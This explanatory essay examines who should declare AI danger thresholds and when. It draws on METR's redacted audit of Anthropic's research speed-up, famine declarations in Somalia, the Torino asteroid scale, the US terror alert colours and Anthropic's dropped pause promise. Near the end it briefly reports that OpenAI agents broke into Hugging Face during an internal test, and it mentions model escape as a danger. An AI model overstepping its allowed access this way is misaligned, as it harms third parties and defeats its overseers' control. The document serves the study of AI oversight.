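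Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. It studied the company's records, so its assessment was more like an audit than the hacking tests AISI ran on Astra.

METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, where someone can define success and grade the result, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. In its main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1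 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR also guessed, partly from informed judgement, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. In informal polls, according to Brinsa, staff put their average speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on their own work, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may speed up by less, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for it to run.

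Readers can roughly weigh the benchmark figures themselves, but not the rest of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR used that right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research down.

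Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a rival could benefit from a description of how to double the pace of AI research, and publishing one could also make the danger worse. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding almost any detail that showed how fast it was moving, and it alone decided which details to withhold on those grounds.

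Anthropic's control over the data affected the assessment before METR had written anything. The two had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Unlike a redaction, which METR can point to, a dropped check leaves no evidence either way.

The terms had been worse a few weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed another part of Anthropic's safety work, and Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from its internal report and so had fewer secrets to reveal. The longer assessment lost most of its best evidence to redactions, even though it came with better formal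 rights. Greater access will probably lead to more redactions elsewhere too, unless someone other than the company decides what to redact.

### A threshold in dispute

METR's access also let it question one of Anthropic's own threshold decisions. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

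In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, and a single estimate that close doesn't prove anything about motive, but it resembles the famine assessments that clustered just under 20%. AI companies have published too few ratings to check for a similar pattern. The best available check is for an outsider to compare the private and public versions, which METR could do only because Anthropic allowed it.

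METR (2026) had also found problems in an earlier case, Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but considered the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own agreement partly on later evidence, including its own tests. Readers would have learned none of this if METR had said only whether it agreed with the rating.

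### How independent is an evaluator?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition fairly well. The operational condition is harder to meet because METR can't assess unreleased work without a company's permission, and it has acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

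Evaluators and companies also compete for the same people. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. WHO, by contrast, kept its emergency advisers' names secret during the 2009 influenza pandemic. METR also lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with AISI, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. A government that wanted a second opinion on METR's work might find that its own institute relied on METR's methods.

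A company that can choose its evaluator can also replace it with another. Financial auditors have had this conflict of interest for more than a century, because the companies they audit pay them. Laws address it through licensing, professional liability and rules on who may serve. AI evaluators have so far mostly had to write their own rules.

### What experts preferred

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts who should set danger thresholds for AI. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part, from government, business, universities and civil society. Between 126 and 128 of them answered this question. Scores run from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

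| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

"Companies alone", the arrangement closest to current practice in most of the world, scored lowest of the 98 statements in the survey. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored highest, at 1.56, followed closely by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them.

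A panel of everyone with a stake would have the same reasons to compromise as a famine working group. This matters less for setting a threshold than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, because people can debate a threshold for a year and don't yet know which company it will hurt first. For checking whether a system had crossed a threshold, the experts surveyed most favoured accredited third parties (1.28), although that profession barely existed. State bodies scored 0.89 and companies themselves 0.79. Support for third parties fell to 0.46 when the statement also allowed auditors without accreditation.

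Respondents from business were less keen on outside involvement, giving an average score of 0.5 to the idea that a company should tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey may not cover the full range of opinion and may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey also predates the events of 2026. The low score for companies acting alone is still hard to dismiss, because the respondents included people from AI companies.

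### Public bodies

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have the technical staff to judge a model and can handle companies' secrets, but neither can compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce. Both departments also want their countries' AI industries to grow. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear safety agency was likewise part of a ministry that promoted the industry it regulated. A harsh finding would harm Britain less because most of the leading developers are American, but those companies could also stop cooperating with AISI without much harm to themselves.

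The European Commission can demand documents and access to models. Its scientific panel, like WHO's emergency committees, only advises. The commissioners have to consider the evidence, trade with the United States and their own plans for a European AI industry. If the panel's alerts were always public, the Commission would at least have to explain why it had not acted on one.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, and the United States voted against the appointments. The panel has no right to any company's data and reports once a year, so it could not have said anything useful about Astra in August 2026. It is better suited to assessing existing research, as the climate panel does. Its members come from every region, which could give its findings weight in countries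 that have no reason to trust a rating from Washington, Brussels or San Francisco.

### Two proposals

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments legal authority to block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, backed by fines that grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations whose developers earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Each developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports.

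This would separate judging from developing more clearly than current US law does. The financial limits would exempt small developers, so the proposal at least doesn't favour a leading company in the obvious way, by setting rules that its smaller rivals would find harder to meet. The word "engage" is a weaker point. If it lets the developer pick the evaluator and negotiate the terms, the developer could also negotiate redactions like those of November 2026. Anthropic wants governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure that they have funding and enough access. An official body could go further and assign the evaluator, much as a court appoints an expert. The proposal also concentrates on release, while METR was studying models already in use inside the company.

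On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. "Independent checks" could mean anything from METR's arrangement to inspectors with legal powers, and governments will find it easier to agree on the phrase than on either of those. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law, so AISI will probably depend on voluntary access for some time.

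### Independence without evidence

The main objection to taking the decision away from companies is that an independent body might lack the information to make it. A committee of distinguished outsiders who had only press releases to rely on would be poorly informed, and its mistaken declarations could discredit the whole idea.

For some dangers, this is less of a problem than it seems. Once a company sells a model or lets people download it, others can test what it does. Outsiders can sometimes judge well from a distance, as the French regulator did in 2011. The objection is strongest for unreleased models and for questions about a company's own research, because outsiders can see very little of either. METR could not have learned from the market or the models how the private and public versions of Anthropic's report differed.

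In other industries, regulators can get evidence without giving up their independence. Behrens and Özcan describe how companies need a licence to build, run or close a nuclear plant, and how regulators can grant, extend or withdraw it. The American nuclear regulator has long stationed its own inspectors at the plants, and their access doesn't depend on staying on good terms with the operator. AI evaluators have to choose between independence and evidence because companies give them access voluntarily, but a law could require companies to provide it.

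Access would still not be enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can yet "verify" much about the danger of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. We can trust an inspector who reads a pressure gauge in private because everyone agrees on what the gauge measures. With AI, two competent evaluators could read the same files and reach different conclusions, and METR's team was not unanimous. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't find mistakes or improve the methods.

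This is a reason not to copy Britain's threat level, even though it is protected from ministers. The older systems best support an arrangement in which a public body has a legal right to the data, and experts who answer to neither the company nor a minister make the judgment and must publish their reasons. Someone other than the company would decide what to redact. The developer would have no veto, but it would see the draft and could reply, because the subject of a finding may catch real errors, as Israel did when it found that the tables in the Gaza famine report did not match the charts.

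Such a body would still make mistakes, and a government determined to protect its leading company could withhold its funding, as FEWS NET's experience suggests. But its access would not depend on pleasing the company it was judging. Without a law of this kind, an evaluator's main protection is the right METR negotiated to tell readers that a company has removed something important, and the company can decline to offer that right the next time.

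## When should a danger level be declared?

The United Nations declared a famine in southern Somalia on 20 July 2011, when about half of its eventual victims had probably already died. In 2022, tens of thousands of Somalis probably died during another drought, but nobody declared a famine. An institution will usually be late if it waits for proof and wrong if it speaks on every suspicion. How long it should wait depends mainly on the downsides of raising an alarm and the harm caused by delay.

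### Somalia in 2011

Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimated that the emergency caused 258,000 excess deaths (deaths beyond those that would have occurred anyway) between October 2010 and April 2012. About half were children under five. The total depends on the normal death rate assumed for Somalia. Two other assumptions, which they trusted less, gave about 164,000 and 196,000.

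Excess deaths began to mount in October 2010 and passed 20,000 a month in May 2011. UN News (2013) put the peak at about 30,000 a month. According to Global Issues' *Another Somalian Famine* (2017), about 120,000 people had died before the declaration, which is 47% of the 258,000. Rudi Van Aaken, deputy head of FAO's Somalia operation, also put the share at about half, in a BBC interview quoted in Mmegi's *Somali femine killed 260 000*.

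That share is uncertain because surveyors had covered little of the area before May 2011. Checchi and Robinson estimated most of the early deaths with a statistical model, using evidence such as fighting, epidemics and how much grain a day's wage could buy. But the declaration was late whatever the exact share. In July, a survey of farming communities along the river in Lower Shabelle found about 6 deaths per 10,000 people a day, three times the famine threshold.

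FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) describes 11 months of warnings before the famine declaration, including one in March 2011 that specifically mentioned Famine. Global Issues counts 16 early warnings, which met with an indifferent response. Most of the aid came only after conditions had reached Phase 5.

An earlier declaration might therefore have saved many lives, but only if aid could have reached people. Insecurity and restrictions kept relief agencies out of much of the south. Philippe Lazzarini, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, accepted that agencies could have done more before July, but said access to the worst areas had been extremely difficult.

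The delay arose partly because surveyors usually did their first round of the year in June and July. Checchi and Robinson suggested moving it to between February and April, which would have been an easy way to get the evidence sooner without lowering the standard for a declaration.

### Somalia in 2022

In the summer of 2022, after a series of failed rains, the Famine Review Committee projected that Famine would begin in parts of Somalia's Baidoa and Burhakaba districts between October and December. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Somalia* (2022), published that December, found that the thresholds for Famine had not been passed. Aid had increased, the rains were poor but better than forecast, and most prices had stopped rising. The committee had also feared epidemics, and measles did kill many people. The committee warned readers not to mistake the result for an improvement, since deaths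 had been above normal for months and were still accumulating.

*From insight to action* (2023) estimated 43,000 excess deaths in 2022, half of them among children under five. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) estimated 36,200 for that year (95% interval 1,700 to 61,600) and 71,100 from January 2022 to June 2024 (interval 28,200 to 125,100).

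If the low end of the interval for 2022 is right, the drought killed hardly anyone that year, which is hard to reconcile with what surveyors found in the camps. *As deaths continue to accumulate despite assistance* (FEWS NET, 2022) reported that death rates among young children in displaced families in Baidoa and Mogadishu had passed the famine threshold. But acute malnutrition in the areas of greatest concern was about 20% to 25%, below the 30% that the famine scale requires. FEWS NET warned that the drought could kill more people than the 2011 famine without anyone ever finding that the thresholds had been met. Ouchtar and colleagues estimate that it killed a little over a quarter as many people as that famine.

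In 2022 the projection seems to have had much of the effect that the declaration had in 2011, but earlier. FSIN (2023) reports that the projection raised $980 million, and that a statement about the risk of famine in 2017 had raised $1.1 billion. In 2016 and from 2018 to 2021, donors gave about half as much. Better-than-expected rain also helped in 2022, and nobody can say how much the projection and the rain each contributed.

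Some aid officials still thought the system was too slow. In *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?* (Edwards, 2023), Arif Husain, the World Food Programme's chief economist, said that analysts working in war zones needed a method that took hours instead of weeks. Luca Russo, who chaired IPC's steering committee, replied that declaring a famine where there was none would be the worst outcome, because "people will not listen next time". Emily Farr of Oxfam blamed donors for not acting in the earlier phases. Donors did give money in 2017 and 2022 in response to statements that fell short of a declaration, which supports Farr's view to some extent.

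### A rule for when to act

Suppose that acting on a warning costs *C* and, if the danger is real, prevents a loss of *L*. An institution that acts pays *C* whether or not the danger is real. If the probability of danger is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore better when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

This is another form of *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*), because a false alarm costs *F* = *C* and a missed alarm costs *M* = *L* − *C* more than a timely one.

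If the institution must choose now, and *C* is 10 and *L* is 200 (in billions of dollars, say), it should declare at any probability above 5%. If a test is due in a month and gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the danger is real, the institution could instead wait and act only if the test is positive.

If waiting does no harm in itself, the expected cost of this plan has two parts.

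- If the danger is real, the test catches it 90% of the time, and the institution pays 10. It misses the danger 10% of the time, and the loss is 200. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29.
- If there is no danger, the test gives a false positive 10% of the time, and the institution pays 10 for nothing. The average is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 29*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 28*p*. Declaring at once has a loss of 10, so it is better when *p* is above 9/28, or about 32%. At higher probabilities, even a negative result would leave the chance of danger above 5%. The institution would have to act whatever the result, so it has no reason to wait for the test.

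Now suppose that a month's delay makes 60 of the 200 unavoidable. If the danger is real and the test catches it, the institution pays 10 and still loses 60. The average cost when the danger is real rises to 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 200 = 83, and waiting costs 1 + 82*p*. This equals 10 when *p* = 9/82, so the line falls to about 11%.

| Probability of danger | Declare now | Wait, if delay is harmless | Wait, if delay costs 60 | Never act |
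| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 6.6 | 17.4 | 40 |
| 40% | 10 | 12.2 | 33.8 | 80 |

At 20%, the right decision differs between the two waiting columns even though the evidence is the same. Two institutions can therefore agree about how likely a danger is and still be right to declare it at different times. In Somalia in the spring of 2011, waiting was very harmful because thousands of people were dying every month. It was also very harmful when WHO delayed its emergency declarations over Ebola in 2014 and, for a week, over COVID-19 in 2020.

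### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the costs as if they all fell on one party. A company that restricts a dangerous model bears the whole 10, but might bear only 20 of the 200 if the model caused a disaster. If it counted only its own costs, it would not act until the probability of disaster passed 50%. This is a reason to doubt a company's timing even when its estimate of the danger is honest.

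The rule also assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If fighters block the roads and aid can reach only half the people in danger, acting prevents a loss of 100 instead of 200, and the threshold for acting doubles from 5% to 10%. Declaring a danger level is also not the same as acting on it, as Somalia's 16 warnings showed.

The most important omission is how one alarm affects the next. An institution that declares whenever the probability is exactly 5% will see nothing happen after 19 of every 20 alarms, on average, even if its estimates are perfect. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy announces a 5% chance of a wolf, the villagers find none, and they conclude that he is an alarmist. They would need a long record to judge him fairly, because even after 20 such warnings, there is a 36% chance that no wolf would have come.

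The blog worldspiritsockpuppet argues for tolerating false alarms, using the fable of the boy who cried wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as turning out for nothing, up to 99 false alarms are worth one real rescue, provided the villagers still come the hundredth time. The blog's author had heard people ask whether AI safety advocates had "cried wolf" over an earlier GPT model, but knew of nobody who had.

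The rule can also account for lost trust. Suppose each false alarm adds a loss of 10 by weakening the response to later warnings. The expected loss from declaring is then 10 + 10 × (1 − *p*), and the threshold for declaring rises from 5% to 20/210, or about 9.5%. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, built a fuller version for weather forecasts, in which the share of people who obey a warning depends on how often warnings turn out to be false. In that model, a forecaster can do more good by considering this reaction when choosing the threshold. Missed alarms also damage trust, so concern for credibility does not always favor staying silent.

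### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

False alarms sometimes lead people to ignore later warnings, but less than officials tend to assume. Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf*, an article from an Australian research centre, describes this "warning fatigue" as conventional wisdom. It cites the US National Weather Service, which was trying to reduce its false alarms in 2010 because it expected them to make people complacent.

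Some of the best evidence for the effect comes from tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. Where the false-alarm rate was higher by a typical amount (one standard deviation), deaths were 12% to 29% higher. The study accounted for several other differences between places, but it may have missed some.

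Evidence from hurricanes is more reassuring. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two storms in 1996 and found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little effect on whether people left for the second. Because the study covered only one false alarm, it is weak evidence of how people would respond after many.

In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, reported in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. They followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, but a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Giving them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. Bolton and Katok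 (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, likewise cite earlier findings that people decide better with numerical risks than with a single best guess, though still not as well as they could.

Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, concludes that a false alarm usually won't reduce the response to the next warning if people understand why the false alarm happened. Mackie also notes that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time.

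Nearly all of this research concerns the public facing bad weather. Donors and ministers might be more patient, because they have advisers who can explain a probability, or less patient, because each alarm comes with a request for a billion dollars. Russo's fear that people would ignore the next famine is reasonable, but the weather studies suggest that an institution could reduce the damage by giving a probability beforehand and an explanation afterwards.

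### Famine warnings short of a declaration

Famine analysts can warn early because they have separate terms for what is happening, what they expect and what they fear. They call the last a "risk of Famine", which FEWS NET defines as meaning that Famine would occur in a scenario that is worse than the most likely one but still has a reasonable chance of happening.

IPC's *Somalia* (2026) gave a warning of this kind in September. Analysts expected about 26,000 displaced people in Baidoa to be in Catastrophe between October and December, too few for the whole displaced population there to be classified as in Famine. But El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that changes rainfall around the world, threatened to bring floods. If flooding and displacement were more severe than expected, the displaced people in Baidoa would face a risk of Famine.

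In November, IPC withdrew the warning because the severe flooding had not happened. It kept the area in Emergency and cut its national estimate of people in Crisis or worse only from 5.4 million to 5.3 million. Anyone who had read the September statement carefully could see what had changed, because the analysts had named the event that would cause a famine and said within about two months that it had not occurred. This is close to what Mackie recommends, although a headline reading "famine risk recedes" could still leave people thinking that Baidoa was safe.

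The main weakness of a "risk of Famine" statement is that it gives no probability. A "reasonable" chance could mean 10% or 40%, which call for different decisions under the rule above. The famine scale could at least give a probability range, as the climate panel does.

On 12 October 2026, between full rounds of analysis, IPC issued an alert for Sudan without assigning any area to a new phase. IPC's *Sudan* (2026) reported critical levels of acute malnutrition across much of Greater Darfur and a sharp rise in the number of severely malnourished children entering treatment. An analysis from May had already found some of these places at risk of Famine. Drought had spread across more than half the country, and fighting and lack of money were hampering aid.

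An alert like this means people don't have to wait months for a formal result when the direction is already clear, but it is easier to misunderstand. The WHO press release carried by allAfrica (2026) described "a growing risk of famine" across parts of Darfur and Kordofan. Readers could not tell from those words whether analysts had made a technical finding of "risk of Famine" in new areas or were using the phrase in its everyday sense.

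### The asteroid that rose to level 3

Astronomers rate the danger from an asteroid or comet on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10. The level depends on the probability of a collision and the energy it would release. Level 3 covers an object that has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth and could cause local destruction. According to the level's definition, new observations will most likely move the object to level 0, and the public should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away.

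A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It was about 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. On 27 January 2025, its estimated probability of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, and the asteroid rose to level 3 on the Torino scale. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Within a week, the estimate had fallen to a few thousandths of one percent, and the asteroid was back at level 0.

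The rise was an ordinary result of better measurement, though it looked alarming. An asteroid that is going to miss will often look more dangerous shortly before it looks safe. At first, astronomers know only that it will cross somewhere along a long strip of space. If the strip is 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. If new observations shorten the strip to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. Once further observations shrink the strip so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost zero.

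Nobody had to retract anything, because a 3% chance of impact means a 97% chance of a miss, and anyone who had read the definition knew what to expect. The early warning also required little action. Astronomers mainly needed telescope time at level 3, and they had almost eight years before the possible impact. If level 3 had obliged governments to evacuate cities, announcing it at a 1% chance of impact would have been much harder to defend.

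### Timing for AI

An AI model can become more capable between tests because its maker trains it further or somebody gives it better tools, whereas an asteroid does not change course when astronomers look at it with a better telescope. A low rating for an AI model may therefore be out of date when people read it.

One answer is to act far enough before the threshold to leave time to prepare. Suppose the danger line is a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks, and safeguards take three months to build. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier estimates suggested, they will grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, while engineers build the safeguards. The company should therefore start building them when its best model reaches a time horizon of 24 / 1.7, or about 14 hours.

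METR's tests in early 2026 were too imprecise to distinguish a model with a 14-hour time horizon from one with a 24-hour horizon. Google DeepMind allows for such imprecision by setting its alert thresholds below its critical levels. The gap needs to be larger when measurements are worse.

The clock for declaring a danger level should also start before a model's public release, because companies use their models internally first. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test inside the company, so a declaration on release day would have come too late for that kind of harm. OpenAI did better with Astra, giving notice almost four weeks before release, when it still couldn't say whether the model had reached Critical. For dangers such as theft of a model or an escape from its test environment, delay matters from the time the company first has a working version.

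Timing matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can add safeguards later or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove many of the safeguards. If the developer publishes the model before the test results come back, the whole loss of 200 may already be unavoidable. The test then comes too late to help, so the line for acting before publication falls back to 5%.

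Holding the model back for a month is usually better than either publishing it or restricting it for good. Suppose postponement causes a loss of 1, a permanent restriction causes a loss of 10, and the developer keeps the model secure in the meantime. The expected loss is then 2 + 28*p* from waiting for the test and 200*p* from publishing at once. Postponing is therefore better than publishing if the probability of danger is above about 1%, and better than an immediate permanent restriction if it is below about 29%. A temporary measure lets a developer respond to a small probability of danger without claiming that the danger is real.

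The numbers would change if an equally capable model were already available to download. Holding back a second one would then prevent much less harm, but researchers and small companies would still lose the use of it. Somebody has to weigh the harm prevented against that loss before the weights are published, because an open-weight developer can't lower the risk if the danger is discovered afterward.

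## What should follow from a declaration?

Safeguards that cause little disruption should follow a declaration automatically, while a very disruptive step such as halting training should need a separate decision with published reasons. People soon ignore a danger level that changes nothing, as Americans learned to do with their government's colour-coded terrorism alert. But if a declaration automatically triggers very disruptive steps, whoever is responsible for making it has a reason not to. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that its own safety rules discouraged it from declaring that a model was dangerous.

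### Nine years of yellow and orange

The US government introduced the alert system in March 2002, with five levels from green ("low") to red ("severe"). Federal agencies had to take protective measures at each level. States, cities and businesses could choose whether to do the same, and the public got little more than advice to stay alert.

The level started at yellow, the middle level, and never went lower. The government raised the national level to orange five times by the end of 2003, returned it to yellow in January 2004, and never changed it again. It used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. It put all other flights at orange that day and left them there until the system ended, so travellers heard the same warning for more than four years.

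The levels did cost cities money. The US Conference of Mayors estimated in March 2003 that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security. But the officials who raised the level did not pay most of that bill, and police chiefs could not tell from the colour which buildings to guard.

A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the public had little confidence in it. In April 2011, the Department of Homeland Security replaced the old warning, which was always on, with alerts that describe a specific threat, recommend what to do and expire on a set date. It then issued no alerts for more than four years, and in December 2015 it added a milder "bulletin" for threats that did not justify an alert.

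The new system did not force anyone to do more. Its designers assumed that people mainly needed to know what to do and when the danger had passed. That assumption seems sensible, but the system went so long without issuing an alert that it provides little evidence for or against it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it could not put the safeguards required at each capability threshold in place in time. The ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025 took a lot of work but were manageable. Staff generally understood the later levels to require protecting models from government-backed thieves. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of the policy, citing a report in which RAND, a research organization, called the highest standard of security "currently not possible".

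Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company while doing the public little good. He had felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

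Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and was defending looser rules, so this is partly advocacy. But other cases fit his account. Anthropic had been willing to act on "cannot rule out" when the consequence was ASL-3. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at its Critical level. In July 2026, several outside experts thought the break-in at Hugging Face might have met that level's definition, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI did not confirm this. It declared a model Critical about a month later, four days after restarting its largest training run.

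The research organization GovAI compared the old and new rules in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards but turned the most demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It dropped its promise to pause and instead publishes a "Risk Report" every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally, and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals. It also replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with one close to the higher of the two. At the lower threshold, it had promised to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

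Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause, which allowed weaker safeguards if a rival crossed the same threshold without equivalent ones. That would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small, even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they preferred.

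Critics reply that the promise was the useful part. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that many people accepted Anthropic building powerful models because they believed it would stop if it could not continue safely. Without that prospect, the company has less reason to finish its safeguards on time, and its rivals have an excuse to promise less. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

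Karnofsky's best reply is that there is a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot yet convince others that it is dangerous. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite a large trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk of biological weapons was high. Karnofsky expected others to see a pause at such a moment as crying wolf. This is a good argument against promising to pause alone at a fixed threshold, but it does not answer the complaint about trust, because anyone who relied on the old promise now has less reason to rely on the new ones.

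### A declaration to investors

Anthropic later provided a partial test of Karnofsky's argument. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors in an amended prospectus that it had "made a determination" that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. In the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, the company had said that the model itself probably did not meet the threshold.

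Under the February rules, this declaration committed Anthropic to pursuing its own roadmap goals rather than pausing. The lighter consequences may well have made it easier to declare. But other pressures may also have played a part. Twelve days earlier, METR had finished eleven weeks at the company and estimated that the speed-up was about twofold, and American law punishes companies that mislead investors. One case cannot show which of these mattered most.

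### Three kinds of consequence

The incentive to stay silent can be written down. Suppose that declaring a danger costs a company *K*, that outsiders would discover an undeclared danger with probability *q*, and that being found out would cost the company *R*. If the company considers only its own interests, it will declare when

*K* < *q* × *R*.

If a pause costs $500 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, a company saves money by declaring only if being found out would cost it more than $2.5 billion. If declaring only requires $10 million of added safeguards, that threshold falls to $50 million. A government can therefore make declaring cheaper, send in inspectors to raise the chance of discovery, or increase the penalties. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation does little on its own. The formula leaves out the benefit of a pause to everyone else, so the cheapest consequence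 isn't necessarily the best.

| What follows a declaration | Strongest argument | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An automatic trigger | Officials cannot hesitate once someone has declared the level | People who would lose from the action fight the declaration instead |
| A duty to act or explain | Someone has to decide and leave a record that others can check | Explanations can become routine |
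| Information alone | Analysts have the least reason to distort the finding | People may do nothing |

Automatic triggers work best when the action is cheap and clearly suits the danger. For example, they suit tighter security around a model that may be able to attack computers, because a false alarm wastes some money and staff time but the company can undo the added security. The vaccine contracts tied to Phase 6 in 2009 were a poor use of an automatic trigger because the phase did not measure severity.

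If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the UK's 2% target, the Bank of England's governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the bank will do about it. The governor first had to write one in 2007. In 2010 and 2011, the governor wrote one roughly every three months, and the repetition probably made each letter less embarrassing. Still, the duty to write these letters never gave the statisticians who measure inflation a reason to change the figure.

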